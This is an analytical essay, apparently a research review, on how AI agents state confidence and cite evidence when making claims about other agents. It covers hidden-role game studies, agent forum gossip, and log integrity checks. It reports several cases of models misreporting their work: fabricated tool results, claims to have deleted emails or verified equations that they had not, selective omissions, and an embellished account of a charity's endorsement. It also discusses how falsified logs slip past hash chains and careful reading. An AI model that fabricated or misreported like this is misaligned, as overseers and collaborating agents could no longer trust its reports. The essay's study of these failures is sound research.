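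This suggests that agent B inflates its confidence less when it rates an answer from agent C than when it rates the same answer as its own. It doesn't show that B is accurate about what C did or why. A model can check a quiz answer against its own knowledge of the subject, but B can't use that kind of knowledge to determine whether C altered a log.

Accusations also complicate the distinction between self and other, because a statement like "C altered the log" is about C but written by B. If the bias depends on who made a statement rather than whom it is about, B will overrate its accusations just as it overrates its quiz answers. The remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose might then help here too. A developer would put B's accusation into a user message, as if someone else had made it, and ask B how likely it is to be true. This is a guess about how the bias extends, because their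 experiments covered only questions with objective answers.

### Self-knowledge and records

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's access to its own internal states helps it predict whether its answers are correct. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

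The predictors then had to judge from the question alone, without seeing the answer, whether a model would get it right. Neither model had a clear advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with about the same accuracy. This second comparison reveals little about self-knowledge, because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have done as well.

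Training on past records made a larger difference. The researchers trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, and it predicted whether each model's answers were correct better than a version trained on that model's answers alone. Its AUROC for Llama 3 70B's answers was 0.849, compared with 0.584 when Llama judged, without training, whether its own answers were true. It even predicted the correctness of Qwen3-8B's answers better (0.867) than a copy trained only on those answers (0.835).

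These results favour an outside observer who has records of how C's earlier answers turned out. Such an observer loses little by lacking access to C's internal states, and C itself usually starts each task without those records. But the study used roughly 10,000 graded answers per model, far more than an agent would have after working with C a dozen times. On a different set of questions, the predictor still ranked answers well but was less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.105 compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on that set.

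The predictor could usually judge an answer from its own knowledge of the subject, without knowing which model had given it. When the researchers removed the name of the model being judged from a version that otherwise saw only the question and the chosen option, accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 76.3%. Subject knowledge would help B assess C's answers about chemistry, but it would not help B tell whether C is honest.

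*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. When models were given a record of their past behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they then did. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. Both correlations are low, so even an observer with a record should be cautious about predicting how an agent will act.

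Researchers still disagree about whether models have any private knowledge of themselves. The usual test compares a model trained to predict itself with a second model trained on the same data to predict the first. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the two did equally well. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that success depended at least as much on the explaining model's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself.

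On the other side, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting that behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Such an advantage may not require introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models predict similar models best, and that every model is most similar to itself. If that is right, B should be better at judging another copy of B than at judging an unrelated agent.

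In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents scored each other's work and their own. On a test of common misconceptions, peer scores tracked accuracy more closely than self-scores did. The scores also shifted when the raters could see whose work they were scoring, which is a problem for any group in which agents have reputations.

### Sure about the wrong author

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to an age and gender and say how confident they were. The subjects were people rather than agents, but the task resembles many claims about third parties, since the models had no record of the writers and had to infer hidden facts about them from a message.

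The texts went against age stereotypes. The seventeen-year-old had written the most formal and hedged answer ("I am unsure if I am happy"), and the oldest writer had joked about hockey tickets. DeepSeek V4 attributed the seventeen-year-old's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 trials. The table's accuracy column uses only trials without any hint about where the texts came from. The other columns also include trials that added a label or an instruction.

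| Model | Accuracy (guessing gives 33%) | Average stated confidence | Spread of confidence (standard deviation) | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 68% | 7.0 points | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 88% | 5.7 points | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 62% | 12.6 points | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 8.0 points | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 85% | 7.6 points | −0.27 |
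| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 5.2 points | +0.02 |

The most accurate model was among the least confident, and the least accurate was among the most confident. A listener who chose between these models by their stated confidence would have chosen badly. Only Claude Fable 5 was reliably more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and the difference was slight. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

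The correlations near zero need care, because a model that gives almost the same figure every time can't show a strong correlation. Suppose that a model's chance of being right rose by exactly one point for each extra point of stated confidence. The correlation would then be the spread of its confidence *c* divided by the spread of the outcomes *Y*:

*r* = SD(*c*) / SD(*Y*)

DeepSeek's confidence had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. It was right about 22% of the time, which gives the outcomes a standard deviation of about 42 points. Even if its confidence had tracked its accuracy perfectly, the correlation between confidence and outcomes would have been only 0.13. With a standard deviation of 20 points in confidence, perfect tracking would have produced a correlation of 0.48. DeepSeek may therefore have some internal signal of which guesses are shaky that its stated confidence doesn't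 reflect. However, a narrow range can't explain the negative correlations, including the one for Gemini, whose range was almost as narrow as DeepSeek's.

The study used only three texts, so one text that a model misreads with high confidence can make that model's correlation negative, and other texts might reverse the result. Lee presents the study as a demonstration that such errors happen, not as an estimate of how often. The study also had no human comparison, so the task may be hard for people too.

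Some of the study's variations matter for agents that judge each other. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology final cut its accuracy from 94% to 69%. When the models had to estimate the seventeen-year-old's age without a list of options, no model came within three years more than a third of the time. This is relevant because an agent trying to work out who altered a log often has no list of suspects either.

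### Confidence about hidden roles

Games such as Mafia and Werewolf come closest to directly measuring confidence in claims about other agents. A few players secretly belong to a hostile team, the rest try to identify them through discussion, and the software records every role.

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) had seven agents play Mafia and questioned them privately after each public message. The questions were put to copies of the agents' conversations, so neither questions nor answers affected the game. In 30 games played in Russian by DeepSeek agents, players outside the Mafia made 722 guesses about others' roles with a stated confidence of 80% or more. Confidence in these guesses averaged 89.6%, but 61.4% of them were right. Average confidence was similar in two further batches, where accuracy was 57.7% in one and 49.0% in the other, which used GPT-4o mini.

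The agents had no one to persuade when they gave these figures, so the overconfidence can't be a bluff. The figures may somewhat exaggerate it, because players could also be doctors or sheriffs, and mistaking a doctor for an ordinary villager presumably counts as an error even though no one is wrongly accused. The 722 guesses also come from only 22 games, and an agent that settles on a wrong idea early can repeat it after every message.

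Some of the judgements were also unstable. Karpov and colleagues returned to nine saved moments and asked the agents five times at each to name the most suspicious player. Of all pairs of answers from the same moment, 47% disagreed. All the disagreement came from introductions and night phases, when there was little evidence or the discussion had stopped. At each of the three moments from discussion or voting, all five answers named the same suspect.

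A second study found much better results at high confidence. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), Mittal had ten agents play a version of Werewolf with an extra role, the Jester, who wins by being voted out. After each public statement, the other players said whether it was deceptive and how sure they were. The table gives the share of "deceptive" verdicts that were right.

| Stated confidence in the verdict | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
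|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 24% | 33% | 39% |
| 70% to 85% | 53% | 50% | 62% |
| 85% to 95% | 97% | 90% | 94% |
| 95% or more | 100% | 99% | no verdicts |

Mittal describes the lower range as close to calibrated, but verdicts given at 50% to 70% confidence are right only 25% to 40% of the time, which is clearly overconfident. The confidence scores still separate right verdicts from wrong ones very well, so a listener could act on the verdicts above 85% and ignore the rest.

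The ground truth probably makes the models look better at detecting deception than they are. A statement counted as deceptive if its speaker privately labelled it so, and the same model played every part in a game. Observer and speaker may therefore agree because they share an idea of what counts as deception. Werewolves and Jesters also labelled nearly everything they said as deceptive, so an observer who had guessed a player's role hardly needed to assess each statement. The agents did much worse in Mafia, where they had to guess the role itself.

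Discrimination varies considerably in other games. In *WOLF* (2025), villagers' average suspicion of werewolves was 46%, lower than their suspicion of two kinds of player on their own side. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 open-weight model configurations to rate players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). On average, the smallest models rated true wolves 0.8 points higher than true villagers, and models above 10 billion parameters rated them about 1.3 points higher. The larger models therefore separated the two groups better, but the ratings don't measure calibration because a rating of +2 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

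Ordinary work is harder to score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems and had experts mark which agent was responsible. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but an agent with that record could rarely justify saying that another agent was "definitely" to blame, let alone that a particular action caused the failure.

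### Stated trust and trust in practice

In the main batch of Mafia games, agents voted 86% of the time for the player they had just privately ranked as most suspicious. Trust between conversation partners doesn't show the same agreement between what agents say and what they do.

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each with a copy of itself. They tried to create trust through friendly small talk, a prewritten conversation, or an instruction describing an existing relationship. They measured trust with a questionnaire developed for close human relationships, which included items such as whether the partner behaves consistently, and with a set of investment games with budgets of up to $100,000. Their third measure was persuasion, meaning how often the model abandoned its default answer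 after the partner argued against it. The partner used the same arguments for every trust-building method.

Stated trust was not a good guide to behaviour. Across the methods tested, correlations between questionnaire scores, investment and persuasion ranged from low to strongly negative. Small talk, for instance, made GPT-4o report much more faith in its partner but barely changed how much it invested. All the methods made the models easier to persuade. Measures of the same kind agreed well, so noise probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

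The questionnaire worded its questions as if the partner were asking them, and Buyl and colleagues suspect that the models were partly being polite. When agent B tells agent A about C, B has less reason to flatter C, so the gap could be smaller. In the persuasion test, a model may change its mind for reasons unrelated to trust. The study also didn't establish whether the partner deserved trust, so it can't show which measure was the better guide. If B tells A "I trust C completely," that is weak evidence that B would rely on C when something was at stake. A would learn more from knowing whether B checks C's work.

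### A direct test

In the game studies, researchers ask agents how confident they are about roles or deception and score the answers. No published study seems to have scored the confidence that agents express in their own words when they report on another agent's conduct. Researchers could test this by staging the conduct and the evidence.

Suppose that B and C share a set of files and that a script decides at random, in half of the runs, that C alters the test log. The software records what happened. B sees only the output of a monitor, which raises an alert in 80% of the runs where C altered the log and in 20% of those where it didn't. B knows these rates. The probability that the evidence warrants follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by the ratio of the two rates:

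odds after = odds before × Pr(alert | altered) / Pr(alert | not altered) = 1 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 80%. Alerts from two independent monitors of this kind would raise it to 94%, while one alert and one silent monitor would leave it at 50%, so researchers can make the evidence as strong or as weak as they like. In less artificial tasks they would need some other standard, such as probabilities calculated by fixed rules, whose accuracy would depend on those rules. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program of this kind, which updates the probability of each player's role by weighing each event and the credibility of its source.

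B then writes to A in its own words, without being asked how confident it is. Afterwards the researchers ask a copy of B for a percentage, as Karpov and colleagues did, so that the question can't influence the message. They should also count the runs in which B doesn't mention C, because an agent that speaks up only when the evidence is overwhelming will be right almost every time it does but may still leave A uninformed.

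The test would score each message against both the outcome and the probability warranted by the evidence. If B writes "C definitely altered the log" after a single alert that warrants only 80% confidence, and C did alter it, B was right but still about 20 points too sure. If B had instead stated 80%, B would still look wrong in the one run out of five where C had not altered the log. Comparing messages with the warranted probability avoids this luck, so it can expose overstatement with fewer claims. Outcomes are still needed to check that the monitors behaved as intended and that the calculated probabilities are right.

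To test whether B judges others better than itself, the researchers would repeat the runs with the same alerts, but about a file that B itself might have altered in an earlier session it no longer remembers. Since the evidence would be identical, any difference in wording would come from whom the claim is about.

This test would work poorly for questions about which agent is to blame for a failure, even with a complete log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the same failed run can plausibly be blamed on different agents, depending on which strategy one thinks was right. Motives would be no easier to score, since instructing C to deceive doesn't establish that C meant to.

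Comparing hit rates takes many claims. Suppose that B's "probably" is right 70% of the time about itself and 80% of the time about C. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power), at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290 claims

The number applies to each expression separately, so a study of "probably" and "definitely" would need about 1,160 claims in all if the differences were this size. Distinguishing 75% from 80% would take about 1,090 claims per group.

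The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from the same run are not. If each run yields five claims whose outcomes correlate at 0.2, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 520 claims per group. Separate short runs with one claim each would avoid this, and a staged log makes them easy to produce.

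## What agents cite as evidence when they talk about each other

Unlike in a staged experiment, where researchers control what B has seen, readers of a public forum have only the source that the speaker gives. Hua and colleagues studied how speakers give sources on two forums. Moltbook resembles Reddit, but its account holders are AI agents. PTT is a large bulletin board where people in Taiwan write in Mandarin. The Moltbook posts date from the platform's first seven weeks, January to March 2026. The PTT posts come from six boards and span 2004 to 2024.

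A post counted as gossip if it passed judgement, good or bad, on a specific third party without addressing that party. Telling everyone else that a rival is a fraud was gossip, but saying so to the rival was a confrontation. Passing on somebody else's criticism also counted as gossip.

Claude Sonnet 5 applied this definition to 1,500 random posts from each forum and found gossip in 35.4% of the PTT posts and 2.5% of the Moltbook posts. More than half of the Moltbook sample was automated messages about crypto tokens, and excluding them raises its rate to 5.8%. Also excluding gossip about human celebrities narrows the gap to 13.8% on PTT and 5.3% on Moltbook. Much of the remaining human gossip comes from Boy-Girl, a board about relationships. The basketball board's rate without celebrities was only 1.4%, but comparing it with Moltbook's is uneven because famous agents still counted as targets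 there. About two thirds of the agents' gossip was about other agents, and about a fifth was about the agent's own human.

### Documents and first-hand experience

The random sample contained only 37 agent posts with gossip, too few to study wording, so Hua and colleagues added posts they found through keyword searches. Claude Opus 4.8 then coded how each judgement marked its source. The first two columns of figures below show the main result, for judgements of peers. The other two columns describe groups of posts that differ in subject.

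| Source given for the judgement | Agents on other agents (133 passages) | People on partners, friends and colleagues (423) | Agents, posts found by searching for talk about their own humans (37) | People, random posts, mostly not about peers (474) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person witness | 17.3% | 49.2% | 43.2% | 15.2% |
| Quotation or document | 36.8% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 28.3% |
| Relayed from someone else | 12.0% | 18.4% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
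| Unmarked | 33.8% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 45.4% |

When agents judged peers, they offered a quotation, screenshot, log or hash about four times as often as people did, and cited what they had observed themselves about a third as often. (A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.) Hua and colleagues overstate this contrast by calling it an order of magnitude.

The human and agent passages also differed in subject. Of the 423 human passages, 404 came from Boy-Girl, where people mostly described partners and former partners, whose behavior they had usually witnessed. An agent on Moltbook knows its peers mainly through what they write, and the coding rules counted a quotation from the target as a document. An agent quoting a peer's post was therefore put in a different category from a person describing what a partner did, although the two are doing much the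 same thing.

The last two columns suggest that the evidence cited depends more on the subject than on whether the speaker is an agent or a person. In the posts found by searching for agents' talk about their own humans, agents cited first-hand experience almost as often as people did when discussing their partners. People posting on all kinds of subjects relied on documents much more, and on their own observation much less, than people discussing their relationships. This evidence is thin, since the search-based sample had only 37 agent posts and about a third of them turned out to judge other agents. But it gives little reason to think that agents generally prefer documents.

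The coding of the posts is a more serious concern for the main comparison than the sample size. With 133 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the agents' use of documents runs from about 29% to 45%, well above the human figure. But two human annotators agreed little more than chance would produce on how posts marked their sources (0.11, where 1 is perfect), and the model's labels agreed with theirs at 0.33 and 0.29. Coding mistakes could have created the difference between the two forums if they depended on language or subject, for instance if the model was better at detecting witnessing in a Mandarin story about a date than in an English post about a rival's output. Random mistakes would only have made the two forums look more alike.

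### Replies and authorship

Hua and colleagues also coded whether replies agreed with the opening judgement or challenged it. At least one challenge appeared in 21.3% of the 61 Moltbook threads that had a usable reply, compared with 65.1% of 169 PTT threads. Among threads where a reply agreed, 83.6% on Moltbook and 44.7% on PTT had no later challenge. Moltbook threads were shorter, but this doesn't explain the gap. Among threads with at least three relevant replies, 27.8% on Moltbook and 65.5% on PTT contained a challenge.

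The size of the difference is uncertain. When Hua and colleagues corrected the coding using two human annotators' judgements, challenged threads remained between 1.5 and 3.6 times as common on PTT, but some of the error ranges included no difference.

A lack of challenges doesn't mean that anyone checked the evidence. In one Moltbook thread, the opening post dismissed an absent agent's explanations of itself as "evidence of accommodation". Fourteen replies agreed and none objected. They added other charges, for example that the target's fluency signalled "stagnation, not growth". The charges that Hua and colleagues quote are interpretations of how the target writes or is built, and none describes anything it did. A reader would be wrong to count this thread as fifteen independent assessments. Hua and colleagues also don't compare how often agents challenge documented and undocumented judgements,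 so their study can't show whether agents are more willing to dispute a claim that lacks a source.

It is also unclear how much of this talk comes from agents acting alone. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that a human operator sets each agent's beliefs, style and topics in configuration files. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for more direct involvement, reasoning that an agent on an automatic schedule posts at regular intervals. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The 54.8% figure may be too high, because an agent that responds to unpredictable events would also post irregularly. By contrast, *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people steered 15% to 20% of active posters. *The Platform Is Mostly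 Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that the platform's data can't show whether a given account is autonomous.

A reader who can't tell whether a person dictated an agent's post also can't tell whose observation the post reports. If a person tells an agent to post "I watched C fake its results", the person may have watched C while the agent saw nothing.

### Checks that never happened

The Moltbook study records what source a post claims, not whether the source exists or supports the judgement. An agent may invent an observation or cite a real document that supports a different claim. It may also quote accurately but leave out a line that changes the meaning, or present another agent's report as its own observation.

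Most measurements of invented observations concern agents' reports on their own work. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. The model gave a dishonest answer in 14.1% of 688 cases. In all but one of these, it stated a value that the tool's result couldn't support; in the other, it invented a reason for withholding the value. The model never answered dishonestly when the tool returned an error message, but it did so in 45.3% of cases where the tool indicated success and replaced the value with the word "redacted".

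Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. Six models were shown an explicit tool failure, such as a crashed test program, and still claimed success in 22.8% of responses. The prompts help explain the difference between the two results. In the first three models tested, false claims of success were almost absent under neutral prompts but reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. Models seem to admit a visible failure when the prompt allows it.

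Giving models room to report failure helped in both studies. In one, a general instruction to be transparent cut false reports of success to 9.3%, and a required format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action cut them to 0.8%. In the other, Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers to 0.9% by making the model declare whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered. Both studies concern models reporting their own failures, but the results suggest a risk when agent A asks agent B about agent C. If A asks "Did C alter the log, yes or no?", B may invent a check to support its answer. A would do better to allow "I couldn't open the log" as a reply.

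Newer models differ widely in how often they misreport what they did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks involving email, shopping and music, and added pressures such as a notice from an authority or a corrupted file. A judge model compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. Among runs with a clear verdict, the judge found deception (a misleading report, whatever the agent intended) in none of Claude Opus 5's, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In one case, Gemini reached a usage limit and deleted no emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. Because these rates differ so much, discounting every agent's claims by the same amount to allow for invented checks would be inaccurate.

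Specific details don't make such claims safer to trust. GLM 5.3 FlashX, another model in that study, wrote fake tool outputs with identifiers for shopping returns that had never gone through. *AgentAM* (2026), which tests an agent for laser-based metal printing, reports that in 80.4% of the runs where the model called no tool, it wrote out an imitation of a tool call. Most of these runs stopped there, leaving the user with meaningless markup, but 17.5% of all runs also contained an invented result that the model presented as real. One such result included a confidence interval and a measure of statistical fit. An agent that can invent these could also invent a line number or timestamp when it accuses another agent.

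The surrounding software can also cause false reports. Across 13 mostly older models, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of the runs that ended in wrong answers. In the commercial models' runs without a tool call, the model had nearly always written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before running the tool. Such a model claims a result it never received, but it might behave better in another program.

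The problem also occurs outside purpose-built tests. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model updating a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't.

### Real records, wrong conclusions

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models the records of coding agents' runs. They asked each model to explain what the agent had done, what fault it was dealing with and whether its fix had worked, and to quote the passages that supported the answer. The researchers then used a fixed rule to determine who had written each quoted passage. The models also judged which of their citations rested on something other than the agent's own account, such as test output.

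| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model identified the fault | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Citations that rested on more than the agent's own account | 69% | 41% | 48% |
| Citations that the model believed did so | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Citations quoting text that wasn't in the material | 4% | 7% | 15% |

The models usually identified the fault correctly but overestimated the quality of their evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 had also powered the agents whose records it read here, so it was judging work by copies of itself. On later runs by agents built on GPT-5.5, the gap between Claude's belief and the rule's verdict was 30 percentage points, compared with 18 in the table. Errors in the rule may explain part of these gaps, since human annotators agreed with it on 82 of 100 citations, but they could hardly account for gaps of 46 or 55 points.

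If agent B writes "the log shows that C's fix worked", it may be citing a passage where C says the fix worked. The log is real, and the fix may well have worked, but the log provides no evidence beyond C's own statement. Scoring B only on whether its conclusions were true would miss this failure of evidence match.

Nobody seems to have counted how often agents quote selectively when they accuse each other. The nearest figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose judge sorted 414 deceptive reports by type. In 69 of them, the agent had left out an important fact it knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, added the songs a user wanted but stopped removing others after a notice threatened its eligibility for future work. It then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions, which it described accurately.

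Agent B could mislead agent A about a rival, C, by quoting the line where C opened the test log and omitting the next one, where C closed it without saving. A would need the full log of C's actions to notice, and even an honest B may have only part of it. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, had failed to record some of the model's messages in 19 of 28 runs, with no interference from the researchers, and that the resulting records looked complete.

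### Hearsay that becomes observation

Unsupported rumour, marked by phrases such as "I heard that", accounted for 1% or less of gossip on both Moltbook and PTT. Agents may repeat rumours more often than that, because the study would miss those repeated without such a phrase. An agent that hears from D that C altered the log could write "C altered the log", which the study would code as unmarked, or "I saw C alter the log", which it would code as a witness account.

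AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how an AI agent's claim grew over dozens of emails. In the organisation's AI Village, several models work towards shared goals and exchange emails with people outside. They offered a tool to the charity Heifer, which replied that it couldn't accept the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Sonnet later told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speeds, although the model o3 had tested them. At one point, Sonnet said that Heifer's senior director had tested the tool.

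This single episode doesn't show how often agents do this. But it is close in structure to a claim about a third party, because the agents were telling one outsider what another had done and concluded. Sonnet attributed a real test by o3 to Heifer. Nothing in the wording revealed the change, so GiveDirectly would have had to ask Heifer to discover it.

### What a log can prove

If agent B tells agent A "I saw C change the file," A has nothing to inspect. A can ask B to repeat or explain the claim, but it would still be relying on B's word. If B instead says "C changed the file; see line 412 of the server log," A can check that line, provided it has access to the log. If the line doesn't exist or records something else, A can reject the evidence without guessing whether B is honest.

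*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a procedure for checking the evidence agents cite. An agent submits each claim with the type of evidence and the location of its source, and a verifier retrieves the original. If the claim is an exact figure, the verifier compares it with the stored value. If the claim requires interpretation, a separate model is given only the claim and the cited passage and judges whether the passage supports the claim. In one example, the verifier can't retrieve the source cited for a claim that an agent had emailed a report, so it rejects the claim. The procedure catches invented sources and can catch real ones that don't support the claim. It is weaker against selective quotation, because the model isn't given the text that follows the passage.

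If agent B publishes the hash of a log today and gives agent A the file next week, A can confirm that nobody has changed the file in between. The hash can't show that the log was accurate when B made it. If B posts the hash but never shares the file, A can't use the hash to check anything.

As a test, Dai and colleagues made a program record its own runs falsely. In 14 runs it left out a message from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The program protected its record with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a hash linking it to the one before. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the program had computed it over the false record.

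Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records. When the researchers changed one passage in a record, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly labeled 5% of the unaltered ones as altered. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% of the altered copies and mislabeled 10% of the unaltered ones.

A second, independently written record worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the messages between the program and the model from outside, then compared the two records. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations in runs by agents built on GPT-5.5. It raised no false alarms about invented content in the 84 untouched records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

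When agent B cites a log of agent C's actions, agent A needs to know who wrote the log as well as whether it is intact. If B kept the log, it is still only B's claim about C. A log from the server that stored the files involved is better evidence, because B can't easily rewrite it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services issue receipts for the actions they receive from agents. A missing receipt would prove little, since C could have acted through a service that issues none. A service could also conspire with an agent's operator to issue false receipts.

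In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies the rule, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and how they lead to a verdict. A single authenticated violation is usually enough to refute the claim that an agent followed a rule throughout March, but to support that claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action. If a necessary record is missing, the verdict is undecidable.

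A single log entry can sometimes support an accusation, but praise such as "C never touches the test log" needs complete logs. Some accusations need them too. The claim "C had no permission to edit the file" relies on there being no record of permission, but the record might be missing because the server lost an hour of data.

This also limits what a reader can conclude from the high share of documents on Moltbook. The category combines quotations of other critics, screenshots, links, logs and hashes. Some would let a reader open an independent record, while others only repeat what somebody said in a form that is harder to question. The study doesn't show how many of the agents' documents a reader could have checked.

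## How listening agents respond, and what discussion does to confidence

Agent A often can't open the log that agent B cites, so it must rely on B's message. How A reacts to the wording then partly determines what it does next. Most tests of that reaction use quiz answers instead of accusations, so they show how listeners treat hedged or confident wording in general.

### Model judges and hedged answers

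*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedged or confident wording changes a model's verdict on an answer. The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions. Humans had already marked each one correct or incorrect. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each answer, one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure" and one with a booster such as "very confidently", and human annotators edited them to sound natural. Five models then saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and judged whether that version was correct.

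The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, boosted | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
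| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Four of the five judges penalised hedges even when the answer was right. The fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. The penalty was smaller for the Bing chatbot's answers. GPT-4o accepted 88.9% of its right answers without hedges and 82.3% with them.

Hedging also made most judges reject more wrong answers, but GPT-4o still became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 75 points to 62. For Llama 3 70B, the gap grew from 63 points to 68.

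A listener without a reference answer has good reason to trust a hedged claim less, because the hedge may be its only clue that the speaker is unsure. These judges had the correct answer, so they didn't need that clue. Some of the hedges read like refusals ("I cannot provide a definitive answer, but ..."), and a strict judge might give no credit for those. But hedging seemed to make little difference to human judges. On a sample of 100 answers, they agreed with the known verdicts 87.3% of the time for plain and boosted versions and 87.0% for hedged ones.

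A second test more closely resembles agents giving rival accounts. The judges saw a right and a wrong response to the same instruction and had to pick the right one. When both responses were plain, Llama 3 8B picked correctly 77.0% of the time. When only the right response contained a hedge, its success rate fell to 46.8%, slightly below chance. GPT-4o's rate fell from 93.3% to 88.3%.

Boosters such as "definitely" didn't help the wrong response. When the right response was hedged, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate if the wrong response was boosted (90.3%) than if it was plain. Clumsy phrasing may be part of the reason, since one boosted response reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". Still, plain statements were the most convincing for most of these judges. If the same applies to accusations, agent B would be more convincing if it wrote "C altered the log"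 than "C definitely altered the log", and a monitor that looks only for boosters would miss the plain version.

Hedging can also reverse a judge's preference between two speakers. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses reduced that to 22.8%. Both responses in a pair could be right, so the judge may have used the hedges to break ties.

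All five judges are old models. Larger ones were generally less sensitive to wording, but GPT-4o still reacted to hedged answers. Changing the judges' instructions reduced this sensitivity but did not remove it. A developer can repeat the test on a current agent by sending it the same claim with and without "probably".

### When people are the listeners

Unlike the human judges who ignored hedges, participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had no reference answer. They took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned bonuses.

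When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers gave that answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. The difference was larger when the persuader argued for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%). In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 was also more persuasive than people when arguing for wrong answers, but not when arguing for right ones.

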